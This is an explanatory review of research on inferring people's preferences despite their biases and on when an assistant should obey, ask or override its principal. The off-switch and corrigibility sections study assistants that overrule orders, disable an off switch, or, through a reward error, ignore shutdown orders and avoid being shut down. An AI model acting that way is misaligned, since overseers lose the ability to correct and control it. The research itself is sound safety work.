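An assistant that ignores a person's false beliefs can infer goals that the person does not have. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a person who compares two short clips of a robot on a grid and wants it to reach a treasure quickly. She prefers the clip in which it moves to the left edge, because she wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. If the assistant knows the real layout and assumes that she does too, it concludes that she values the left edge for its own sake.

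Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is to model her as scoring each clip by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T),$$

where $r$ is the reward for each step and $V$ is her own estimate, right or wrong, of the reward that will follow from the last state. The assistant learns both, so it can explain her choice by a high $V$ at the left edge and leave $r$ unchanged. They proved that, under two axioms, any $r$ that fits her choices in this way also ranks complete futures as she does. One axiom requires her to judge every clip by the same picture of how the future unfolds. The other requires a reward function that ranks complete futures without favouring early rewards, so the result covers the misinformed passenger but not the impatient one.

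*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models false beliefs and impatience together. Its program represents many possible people, who differ in how much they value each restaurant on a map, their beliefs about which restaurants are open, their discount parameter $k$, their level of random noise and their discounting type. A naive hyperbolic discounter does not foresee that she will change her mind, while a sophisticated one does. The program infers all of these characteristics at once from the route a person walks.

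Alice walks the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a donut shop and she goes in. If she had simply wanted donuts, she would have gone to another branch closer to where she started. If the branches are identical and she knows about both, the program infers that she either chooses very noisily or is naive. A naive Alice must prefer the café to donuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts up close. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut shop, perhaps because she foresaw the temptation. If a noodle shop on her route is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

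Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with people's judgements, because the walkers are invented and have no true preferences to check against. They showed 120 people evidence that the walker usually preferred the café. These people rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people saw one of the routes without that evidence and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program ranked the same three explanations highest.

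In the last test, a walker chose donuts twice and the café once. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café, while a version that did not account for time inconsistency favoured donuts. Of 50 people who judged her preference, 54 per cent chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This suggests that people do not simply count choices, but it only weakly supports the program's answer, because an even split is within the margin. The judges and the program could also be making the same mistake.

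### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Evans and colleagues assumed in advance which errors people can make. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether an assistant could do without such assumptions. It models a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all her rationality and biases. An assistant can learn only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ from her behaviour. But for any reward function, some planner produces that policy, such as one that produces it whatever the person wants. Without assumptions about the planner, even an assistant that knew exactly what she would do in every situation could not rule out any reward function.

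Take a traveller who always chooses the sure trip. Each of these accounts fits her behaviour perfectly:

- She wants to avoid missed connections and plans well.
- She wants to miss connections and always picks the option that serves her goals worst.
- She has no goals and follows a fixed habit.
- Her only goal at each moment is to do whatever she in fact does.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the standard method of excluding contrived explanations, preferring simple ones, does not rule out the last three, though most people would dismiss them as contrived. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One short instruction is enough to generate the policy from any planner and reward function that explain it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The habit explanation is the policy plus a line or two of code, so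 it is about as simple as an explanation can be, and so is the last one. The traveller who always picks the worst option differs from the sensible planner only by a minus sign on the goals and another on the planner, so simplicity cannot separate those two either.

A sensible account probably needs a longer program. It has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer, but they leave this as a conjecture. Their other results depend on a programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short.

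Armstrong and Mindermann draw on earlier work to show that, whatever policy an assistant adopts, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. This worst-case result doesn't predict what happens with ordinary people, who read each other's wishes fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that an assistant needs some too. But people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and their judgements of their own values can change with the order in which questions are asked.

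*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends one such assumption, resource rationality, which treats errors as the result of using limited time, memory and attention sensibly. An assistant that made this assumption would be more inclined to conclude that a traveller had planned in a hurry than that she perversely picks the worst option. It would also give more weight to choices she had thought about longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had earlier objected that this idea seems extremely difficult to apply in practice and assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

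#### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether weak assumptions would be enough. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and used a neural network to represent her planner. They then tried two methods, each of which needs one more assumption:

- In the first, the assistant knows what she wants in some of the tasks. It trains the network on those tasks, then searches for the rewards that would make the trained network reproduce her behaviour in the others.
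- In the second, the assistant assumes that she is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit her behaviour.

Six kinds of people were simulated, one optimal and five with a bias: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence or underconfidence. Each kind had a version with random noise and one without, for twelve in total. They moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, and seven squares in each grid carried a reward or a penalty. Each method learned from 8,000 demonstrations. Its score is the reward earned by planning with the goals it inferred, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

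| Human model | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes a noisily rational person | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learned planner, some goals known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner that assumes an optimal person | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

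Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one. Without the initial training on optimal behaviour, the second method's score fell to 2.6 per cent, as expected from the impossibility result.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning people's biases was small compared with the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact planner. That holds for people who made no random errors, where the exact planner did best even though it ignored their biases. When people also made random errors, the exact planner's average score fell to about half that of the first learning method. Real people make random errors too, so these results are probably the better guide, and they support learning biases more than the paper's conclusion does.

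### When biased choices reveal more

If the human model is right, a person who makes mistakes can reveal more about her goals than one who never does. Suppose a traveller has a time weight $w_t$ of 3 and never makes a mistake. She takes the sure trip every time, whether her weight on a missed connection is 20 or 40, so the assistant learns only that this weight is above 18. If she is instead noisily rational with $\beta = 0.845$, she takes the sure trip 58 per cent of the time when the weight is 20 and 98 per cent when it is 40. An assistant that knows $\beta$ can therefore estimate the weight from how often she errs.

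*Human irrationality* proves that this difference can be as large as possible. In some tasks, a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about which of many reward functions she has, while a noisily rational person's policy identifies it exactly. The paper also tested nine simulated planners, one rational and eight biased, on 20 small random tasks. With enough data, every bias except a form of loss aversion made the planner's behaviour more informative than the rational planner's at some strength of the bias.

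The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four possible sets of goals. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her goals were, so the assistant learned almost nothing from watching her. One who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to her. On average, the three-step driver's behaviour gave the assistant as much information as narrowing the four possibilities to two.

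These benefits depend on a good model of the human. When the assistant wrongly treated biased people as noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because she cannot see a larger one further away. The noisily rational model implies that she would have gone to the distant reward if it were much better, so the assistant concludes that she values the two about equally.

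However, the human model does not have to be exact. In many cases, an assistant that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness also did little harm. Confusing unrelated biases can do much more harm. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. The student underestimated the work, but an assistant that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

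### What unlimited observation leaves open

Knowing the right bias and its exact strength may still not be enough to infer what someone wants. Skalse and Abate proved this for people who do not discount exponentially, and their gym example shows why. A naive hyperbolic discounter buys a membership but then goes home instead of exercising, a sophisticated one foresees this and never buys it, and a resolute one keeps to her original plan and exercises.

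Two naive discounters with $k = 1$ have different rewards. The first has the rewards from the original example. The second enjoys joining a gym, slightly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it.

| Person | Buying | Exercising | Later benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | $-1$ | $-16$ | $30$ |
| Enjoys joining | $1$ | $-1$ | $0$ |

At the start, buying the membership looks worth 1 to both people. The first expects to exercise, so for her this is the value of the whole plan, while for the second it is the pleasure of joining. Once they have the membership, exercising looks worth $-1$ to both. Both therefore tend to buy the membership and go home, and even if they choose noisily, they are equally likely to make each choice at every step. Without discounting, though, the first person would gain 13 from the whole plan, while the second would do best to buy the membership and go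 home. An assistant that wanted to serve their long-term interests should encourage the first to exercise and leave the second alone, but it couldn't tell which was which by watching them, no matter how long it watched.

Skalse and Abate proved that this ambiguity arises in almost every task of limited length. For any reward function in such a task, another reward function produces the same behaviour but a different best policy for an exponential discounter. The only exception is when the exponential discounter values a reward one step away exactly as much as the observed person does.

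New choices can resolve a particular ambiguity. A gym membership that forced members to exercise would be worth 1 to the first person, the same as the ordinary membership, but only 0.5 to the second. But the theorem also applies to the task with this choice added, so other reward functions would remain indistinguishable. The simulations in *Human irrationality* limit the problem by giving the assistant a short list of possible reward functions, 64 in the random tasks. A designer who does the same for real people has to be confident that the list contains the correct reward function.

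### Inferring biases while giving advice

An assistant that has to help while it is still learning can choose advice that also tests its guesses. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, the human model has two steps. The person first picks the best action $a$ that she can think of, with some noise. She then compares it with the assistant's suggestion $a'$ and switches with probability

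$$P(\text{switch}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_2\,(Q(a') - Q(a))}},$$

where $Q$ is the value of each action as she sees it, biases included, and $\beta_2$ sets how reliably she makes the comparison. A biased person may therefore reject advice that would have helped her. The assistant keeps a joint belief about her goals and biases and updates it after each response. To choose its next suggestion, it runs hundreds of thousands of simulations, drawing a possible person from its belief each time. A suggestion that different kinds of people would answer differently is valuable partly because the answer improves later advice.

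The first test was to plan a day trip of at most 12 hours, choosing from 100 sights. About half of the simulated people had an anchoring bias that made them refuse to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. After two interactions, the assistant identified with 95 per cent accuracy, across 75 runs, whether a person had this bias. From the 18th interaction, its trips were better than those of all the rival methods, which learned the person's goals and then made some or all of the changes themselves. Versions of the assistant that assumed everyone or no one had the bias did worse than the full version after 11 interactions.

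The second test was to manage stocks of three products for 50 steps. The simulated people overestimated or underestimated demand to varying degrees. Average total rewards over 20 runs were as follows:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 123.7 |
| Assistant watches, infers goals and biases, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Advice that assumes no bias | 175.5 |
| Advice that infers the bias | 185.5 |
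| Automation that knows the true goals | 187.6 |

Advice raised the reward by 62 points, but 52 of those points came without any inference about bias. Most of the benefit in this task therefore came from good suggestions that the person could reject. Inferring her bias added a smaller but statistically significant amount.

The people in both tests followed the assistant's own human model, so the results do not show how it would handle a bias missing from that model. They also tended to reject bad advice, which protected them from the assistant's mistakes. The paper notes that some biases could make a person accept bad advice instead.

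### Which of two conflicting choices should count

The day-trip assistant treats the 500-metre limit as a bias. If a distant museum matches the person's interests, the assistant counts adding it as an improvement, and a version that can edit the trip directly may add it without her agreement. But if she dislikes walking, the limit is a preference and the assistant should respect it. Her behaviour could be the same in both cases. The designer settled the question in advance by listing the limit among the person's biases, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

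Economists face the same problem when they use people's choices to measure their welfare. A common response, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman named preference purification, is to treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the "nudge", describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

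*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this approach pictures a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The approach takes the inner agent's rationality for granted, and nobody explains how that agent thinks. The paper discusses an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students received the mug first and then named a price for selling it back, and their median was $7.12. The difference seems irrational because both groups faced the same final outcomes, but that doesn't make $7.12 too high or $3.12 too low.

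In another of their examples, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. An assistant that orders someone's food would see both kinds of choice. It could attribute the afternoon choice to hunger, or infer that a person who has just eaten underestimates how much she will want a filling snack.

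The principles of rational choice do not settle such cases. Many people prefer a certain 500,000 dollars to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of 2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of 500,000. Holding both preferences violates expected utility theory, but the theory does not show which one is the mistake. Asking people to reflect may not settle it either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to this problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

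Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, people often fail to choose the cheapest supplier, and it is reasonable to assume they would rather pay less. The options can be ranked objectively by price, whatever the customer believes, so an assistant can correct her choice. No similar ranking exists for mugs or snacks.

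Defenders of purification deny that it needs an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases it on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. This may answer the psychological objection, but coherence alone does not select a price for the mug, since 3.12 dollars in both situations would be as coherent as 7.12 dollars in both. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* argues that approaches differ mainly in which axiom they choose. Some require a person's true preferences to be the same in every context, while others give priority to consumer sovereignty. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’*, their reply to Hausman, that his position is more limited than the original criticism suggested.

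An assistant could avoid purification by acting only where all of a person's choices agree. Suppose one person gave both of the median prices for the mug. The assistant could safely sell it for 8 dollars or buy it for 3, but it could not tell from her choices what to do at 5. This rule respects both of her choices but gives no answer where they conflict. Nor does it solve the problem of the gym-goer, who wants to exercise when she joins but later wants to go home. Thaler and Sunstein's condition of complete self-control favours the earlier wish. But Infante and colleagues point out that a small child who wants more chocolate than is good for her is not making a mistake, because the desire and the pleasure are both real. By the same reasoning, the gym-goer's wish to go home is not obviously an error, and an assistant that overrides it is paternalistic even if it can cite her earlier plan.

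*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions whether an assistant should aim to satisfy preferences at all. It proposes that people first evaluate their options by separate values, such as health and enjoyment, then try to weigh these values against each other to reach a decision. The weighing depends on the context and sometimes fails to produce an answer. If this is right, the person may have constructed each price for the mug separately, with no single true price behind them, and an assistant would learn more from the person's reasons than from further prices.

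The paper concludes that a general-purpose assistant should follow standards for a good assistant that the people affected have agreed on, instead of maximising any one person's preferences. For narrow tasks, it recommends task-specific standards. These standards give the assistant something to follow when a person's choices conflict, but they would have to specify, for instance, whether a good assistant reminds the gym-goer of her plan, cancels her membership or says nothing.

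## When to obey, ask or override an unreliable principal

An assistant that doubts its principal's latest choice can obey her, ask her, or act on its own estimate of what she wants. The best option for her depends on how sure the assistant is of her wishes and how reliably she chooses. The simplest model of this trade-off comes from research on whether a machine would let people switch it off.

### The off-switch game

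*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes an assistant that is considering a single action, worth $U$ to the principal. The assistant's only aim is to maximise her utility, but only she knows $U$. The assistant can act at once, which yields $U$; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the principal either lets it go ahead, which yields $U$, or switches it off, which yields 0.

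A rational principal lets the assistant go ahead exactly when $U$ is not negative. Waiting is then never worse than the other two options, because she allows good actions and blocks bad ones. Waiting is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant could book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth between $-40$ and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is $-10$ to 90 instead, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The assistant should still ask, but it gains only 0.5 by doing so.

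An unreliable principal can easily wipe out such a small gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model her as noisily rational, so that she approves the action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta U}}.$$

As before, a higher $\beta$ means a more reliable principal. The original paper uses the reciprocal, so there $\beta = 0$ means perfect rationality. If Alice's $\beta$ is 0.1, she approves a hotel 27 per cent of the time when it is worth $-10$ to her, but only 2 per cent of the time when it is worth $-40$.

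| Possible value of the hotel | Book at once | Ask a perfectly rational Alice | Ask Alice when $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-40$ to 60 | 10 | 18 | 16.5 |
| $-10$ to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 39.5 |

Alice is equally unreliable in both rows of the last column, but the uncertain assistant should ask her and the confident one should book without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for an assistant whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

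$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C),$$

where $\pi'$ is the rate at which her probability of approving rises with $U$, and $P(C)$ is the probability that she overrules what the assistant would otherwise have done. The second term is the expected loss if something unrelated to $U$, such as lightning, tripped the switch that often. The first term is the gain from the connection between her decision and $U$, and it grows with the assistant's uncertainty. If she tends to approve the wrong actions, $\pi'$ is negative on average and the assistant has no reason to defer.

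Their example of an assistant that should not defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler could not judge whether it was driving badly, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

A designer could make an assistant defer more by making it less certain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but lowered the principal's reward, and the loss was steeper when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

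#### When asking does not help

Neth points out that the assistant might also mishear the principal's "yes" as "no". In the second hotel example, mishearing one answer in 80 is enough to make booking at once the better choice, even if Alice is perfectly rational. In the first example, the assistant would have to mishear almost one in three.

Neth's other objection is that an assistant may not value information at all. Some decision rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an assistant that follows one may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that if the assistant can learn the principal's wishes in some other way, it may do better to disable the switch, learn them, and then decide. *The Off-Switch Game* also assumes that the assistant is trying to maximise the principal's utility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls getting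 an assistant to do this a difficult open problem.

A perfectly rational principal may still lack information that the assistant has. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a principal wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

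| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | $-5$ (the computer crashes) |
| New | $-1$ (the files remain) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before it runs the code, she should say yes only if she has the new system, and the average reward is 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run old code without asking and to ask only about new code, which raises the average to 1.75. She can then infer from its asking that the code is new. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could leave every decision to her. Garber and colleagues also show that a partial remedy, such as giving the principal more information, can make the best assistant defer to her less.

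### Obeying orders or inferring wishes

The off-switch game ends after one decision. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a principal who gives an order in every round, which the assistant may follow or ignore. The reward for each action is a weighted sum of its features, such as price and travel time, and only the principal knows the weights $\theta$. They define two quantities:

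- Obedience is the probability that the assistant follows the order.
- Autonomy advantage is the average reward from what the assistant does, minus the average reward from following the order.

An assistant that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so an assistant must sometimes disobey to do better. The best possible assistant updates its belief about $\theta$ after every order and takes the action that is best for the average $\theta$. Milli and colleagues proved that if its model of the principal is correct, this assistant never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the principal is perfectly rational. In that case, her latest order is the best action for every $\theta$ the assistant still considers possible, so disobeying gains nothing.

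As the assistant's estimate of $\theta$ improves, its autonomy advantage approaches the maximum, and it follows the principal's orders only when they are optimal. The less rational she is, the more the assistant can eventually gain by disobeying her, but the longer it takes to reach that gain, because her orders reveal less about what she wants.

Suppose the impatient, bold traveller B has ordered the risky trip nine times and then orders the sure one. The assistant may conclude that the tenth order is a slip and book the risky trip anyway. If the order was a slip, overriding it saves her 2.6 penalty points. But if she has an ordinary reason to switch, like the traveller with the Thursday meeting, the assistant overrules a sensible order.

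### When the human model is wrong

#### The wrong level of reliability

An assistant can be wrong about how often its principal makes mistakes. In the earlier example, the assistant initially gave an impatient traveller a 10 per cent probability of being the cautious type C rather than the bold type B, and it switched to the sure trip after seeing her choose it once. It assumed that travellers pick the better trip nine times in ten. If it instead assumes six times in ten, an order for the sure trip raises the probability of C to only 14 per cent. This is well short of the 37 per cent it needs to book the sure trip, so it books the risky trip against her order.

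A maximum-likelihood assistant avoids this problem because it ignores the starting probabilities and picks the $\theta$ under which the orders it has seen are most probable. As long as travellers are right more than half the time, C is more likely than B to order the sure trip, so this assistant obeys in both cases.

Milli and colleagues proved a general version of this result for noisily rational principals. Because the principal's choices depend only on the product of $\beta$ and $\theta$, an assistant that assumes half the true $\beta$ estimates every weight at twice its true value, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. A wrong $\beta$ can change the Bayes-optimal assistant's ranking, because that assistant weighs the orders against a prior and $\beta$ determines how much the orders count.

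They also found that the maximum-likelihood assistant obeys a noisily rational principal's first order whenever any other assistant that acts on an estimate of $\theta$ would. This helps unusual principals, because the assistant does not discount an order merely because few people would want what it implies. But it also treats an ordinary principal's mistaken order as what they want, at least until later orders outweigh it. The assistant is protected only against differences in how much random error a principal makes. A systematic bias, such as overestimating every danger, can still mislead it.

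#### Missing features

Leaving out something that the principal cares about is more dangerous. Suppose that an assistant describes hotels only by price and distance, and the choices are as follows:

| Hotel | Price | Distance | Step-free entrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 1 km | No |
| Second | 100 | 2 km | Yes |
| Third | 120 | 3 km | No |

The principal uses a wheelchair and orders the second of three hotels, the only one she can enter. The assistant scores hotels only on price and distance. Whatever weights it uses, the second hotel's score is exactly halfway between the other two, so it is never the single best choice. The assistant therefore treats her sensible order as a mistake and books one of the other hotels. If it also had a feature for step-free access, some weights would justify her order and it could obey.

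In simulations by Milli and colleagues, assistants whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and some earned less than an assistant that always obeyed. Assistants whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct list, but eventually reached the maximum autonomy advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a model with too many features over one with too few.

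#### A trial period of obedience

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the assistant to detect missing features. If its features are adequate, a maximum-likelihood assistant should obey almost any first order, because almost any single order is optimal for some $\theta$. The assistant therefore starts with a trial period, ten orders long in their test, in which it always obeys. It also checks, for each order, whether it would have obeyed if it had seen only that one. If it would have obeyed nearly all of them, it starts acting on its own estimate of $\theta$. Otherwise, it keeps obeying. When features were missing, an assistant with this check achieved higher reward than one without it, and it did just as well when none were missing.

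However, the check can't detect an inconsistent principal, because it tests each order separately. A traveller who orders the sure trip on Monday and the risky one on Thursday passes, since each order, taken alone, fits some set of weights. The assistant then starts to overrule her based on a $\theta$ that may not describe her at all.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes another failure. Suppose a programming error makes the assistant treat a good action and a bad one as the same, and it always performs the bad one when it acts on its own. During the trial period, the principal keeps ordering the good action. The assistant predicts her orders perfectly, passes the check, and then performs the bad action every time. If the good action was to shut down, the assistant ignores her later orders to shut down.

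Carey's broader objection is that inference offers no protection when the error lies in the assistant's own reward model. In one example, an action yields either 2 or $-50$, with equal probability, while an alternative yields 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that a sign error makes the assistant calculate that the action yields 2 or 54. A faulty assistant will take the action whatever the principal orders, even if she orders it to shut down. In 5 per cent of cases the assistant is faulty and the action really yields $-50$, which reduces the average reward by 2.5. No case can yield more than 2, so the principal loses on average whatever she orders.

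If the designer hard-codes the assistant to obey shutdown orders, the principal can earn 0.9 on average. But a faulty assistant will avoid situations in which she can shut it down, if it is able to. Carey therefore favours a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly and that the assistant has no incentive to disable. The drawback is that such a module would obey an unreliable principal, such as the toddler in the car, as readily as a reliable one.

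### Why asking requires uncertainty

In Milli and colleagues' model, the principal has already given an order and the assistant only decides whether to obey. Benavoli and colleagues return to the question of whether to consult her at all, and they also model how the assistant learns. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents an irrational human as someone who minimises their own utility. Benavoli and colleagues consider this unrealistic and instead assume a person who makes random errors, mostly between options of similar value.

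They describe the interaction as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message to the other. Here, the message is a set of the principal's choices, from which the assistant estimates her utility. The assistant then recommends an alternative to what she would otherwise do. For example, a customer-service worker may be about to refund a customer immediately, and the assistant may suggest asking for the product back first. It can carry out its suggestion, do nothing, or defer to the worker. Benavoli and colleagues proved when deferring is best:

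| Principal | Assistant certain of her utility | Assistant uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | As good as the best alternative | Always best |
| Boundedly rational | Never best | Best in some cases |

An assistant that is certain of an unreliable principal's utility has nothing to learn from her answer and stands to lose if she makes a mistake. It will therefore defer to her only if it is uncertain about her utility, and even then not always. The same holds for the principal with two utilities described earlier, because her choices look like errors to an assistant that assumes she has only one.

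Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned from 30 noisy choices. When the assistant kept only a single best estimate of the principal's utility, as a standard neural network would, it never deferred. Three methods that also tracked uncertainty sometimes deferred, and they gave similar results even though two of them used rough approximations.

The maximum-likelihood assistant obeys most first orders, but because it keeps only one estimate of $\theta$, it would never calculate that asking an unreliable principal was worthwhile. A designer who wants an assistant that obeys first orders and asks good questions has to make it also track its uncertainty about $\theta$.

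If the principal loses anything by responding, an assistant without uncertainty never defers, even to a rational principal. An uncertain assistant defers only if the expected benefit exceeds that loss, so it should ask an impatient principal fewer questions than a patient one who is equally reliable.

The assistant also has to choose what to suggest, and Benavoli and colleagues compare three strategies for doing so. The first suggests the option with the greatest expected improvement. The second suggests the option that the principal is most likely to accept. They call this strategy "corporate" because it leads to many exchanges, which suits a company that charges for each use. The third allows for the principal's errors and looks for a good option that she will recognise as good.

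### Reading actions as deliberate signals

So far, the assistant has read each choice or order literally, as a direct attempt to get the best result. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) proposed that robots should instead expect to be taught and interpret people's actions accordingly, as listeners do with speech. This is the pedagogic assistant described earlier, also called pragmatic.

#### The belief ceiling

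*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows how a literal reading can leave a principal unable to correct the assistant. In its example, the principal and the assistant are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The principal will add the third and the assistant will add the fourth. Shape X needs both new blocks at the side, while shape Y needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect block loses 1.

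Suppose that the assistant starts with probability $b$ that she wants X, and she places her block at the side. A literal assistant reasons that someone who wanted X would always do this, while someone who wanted Y would do it half the time, since Y needs a block in both places. By Bayes' rule, its probability for X becomes

$$\frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ is 0.25, the assistant gives X a probability of 0.4. It still thinks Y is more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the assistant becomes certain that she wants Y. She therefore has no way to get X whenever $b$ is below one third. Assuming that she is more rational does not help, because the formula already describes someone who never makes a mistake.

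A pragmatic assistant reasons one step further. It expects a principal who wants Y to put her block on top, because either position works but the top makes her goal clearer. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean X, and the probability of X rises to 1 for any nonzero $b$. The principal loses nothing by signalling this way, since the clearer action is also a correct step towards her shape. For games in which every goal has such a signal, the paper proves that one round of this reasoning produces the best possible pair of policies.

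Full certainty requires an almost perfectly rational principal. In this paper a larger $\beta$ means greater rationality, the opposite of the convention in *The Off-Switch Game* and *Should Robots be Obedient?*. The pragmatic assistant assumes the principal is choosing her signal for a literal assistant that responds with some noise. When $b$ is below one third, this imagined literal assistant usually builds Y whatever she does, so the better signal improves her chances only slightly. A principal who often overlooks small differences would not choose it reliably. The paper tested its method only on the block example, without human participants.

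#### What happens when people do not signal

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* proves that wrongly assuming a human is literal is safer than wrongly assuming the human is pedagogic, which is a reason to be wary of pragmatic assistants. The paper also tested this result on data from 60 people who had moved through grids with three colours of tile. Stepping on a given colour either was safe or lost the participant 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants only tried to earn points. Others knew that another person would learn from their route and received a bonus for the points that learner earned.

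The researchers ran a literal and a pragmatic program on these routes and measured how often each inferred the right reward function. The pragmatic program did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal program did with people who were. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the literal program with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant.

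One reason is that people vary. The pedagogic model described only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In a simulated population with this mix, the pragmatic program's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal program's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the pragmatic program would still have been ahead. People must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

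A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the teachers' routes far better than a model of either alone, but the pragmatic program was no more accurate when it used the mixed model. The paper proves that a model can be better at predicting what people do and yet worse for inferring what they want.

#### Testing the reply

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that a pragmatic assistant responds more strongly to the principal's actions, and so gives her more control, even if its model of her is inaccurate. The block example allows a direct test. With $b = 0.25$, the average rewards out of a maximum of 2 are:

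| Assistant | Principals who signal | Principals who do not signal |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pragmatic | 2 | 1.25 |

The pragmatic assistant does worse with people who do not signal because half of those who want Y put their block at the side. It takes this as a signal for X and builds the wrong shape. If a share $q$ of principals signal, whichever shape they want, the pragmatic assistant has the higher average when

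$$q > \frac{1-3b}{1-b}.$$

A third of them have to signal when $b = 0.25$, and 78 per cent when $b = 0.1$. The rarer the unusual wish, the larger the share who have to signal before a pragmatic reading helps on average.

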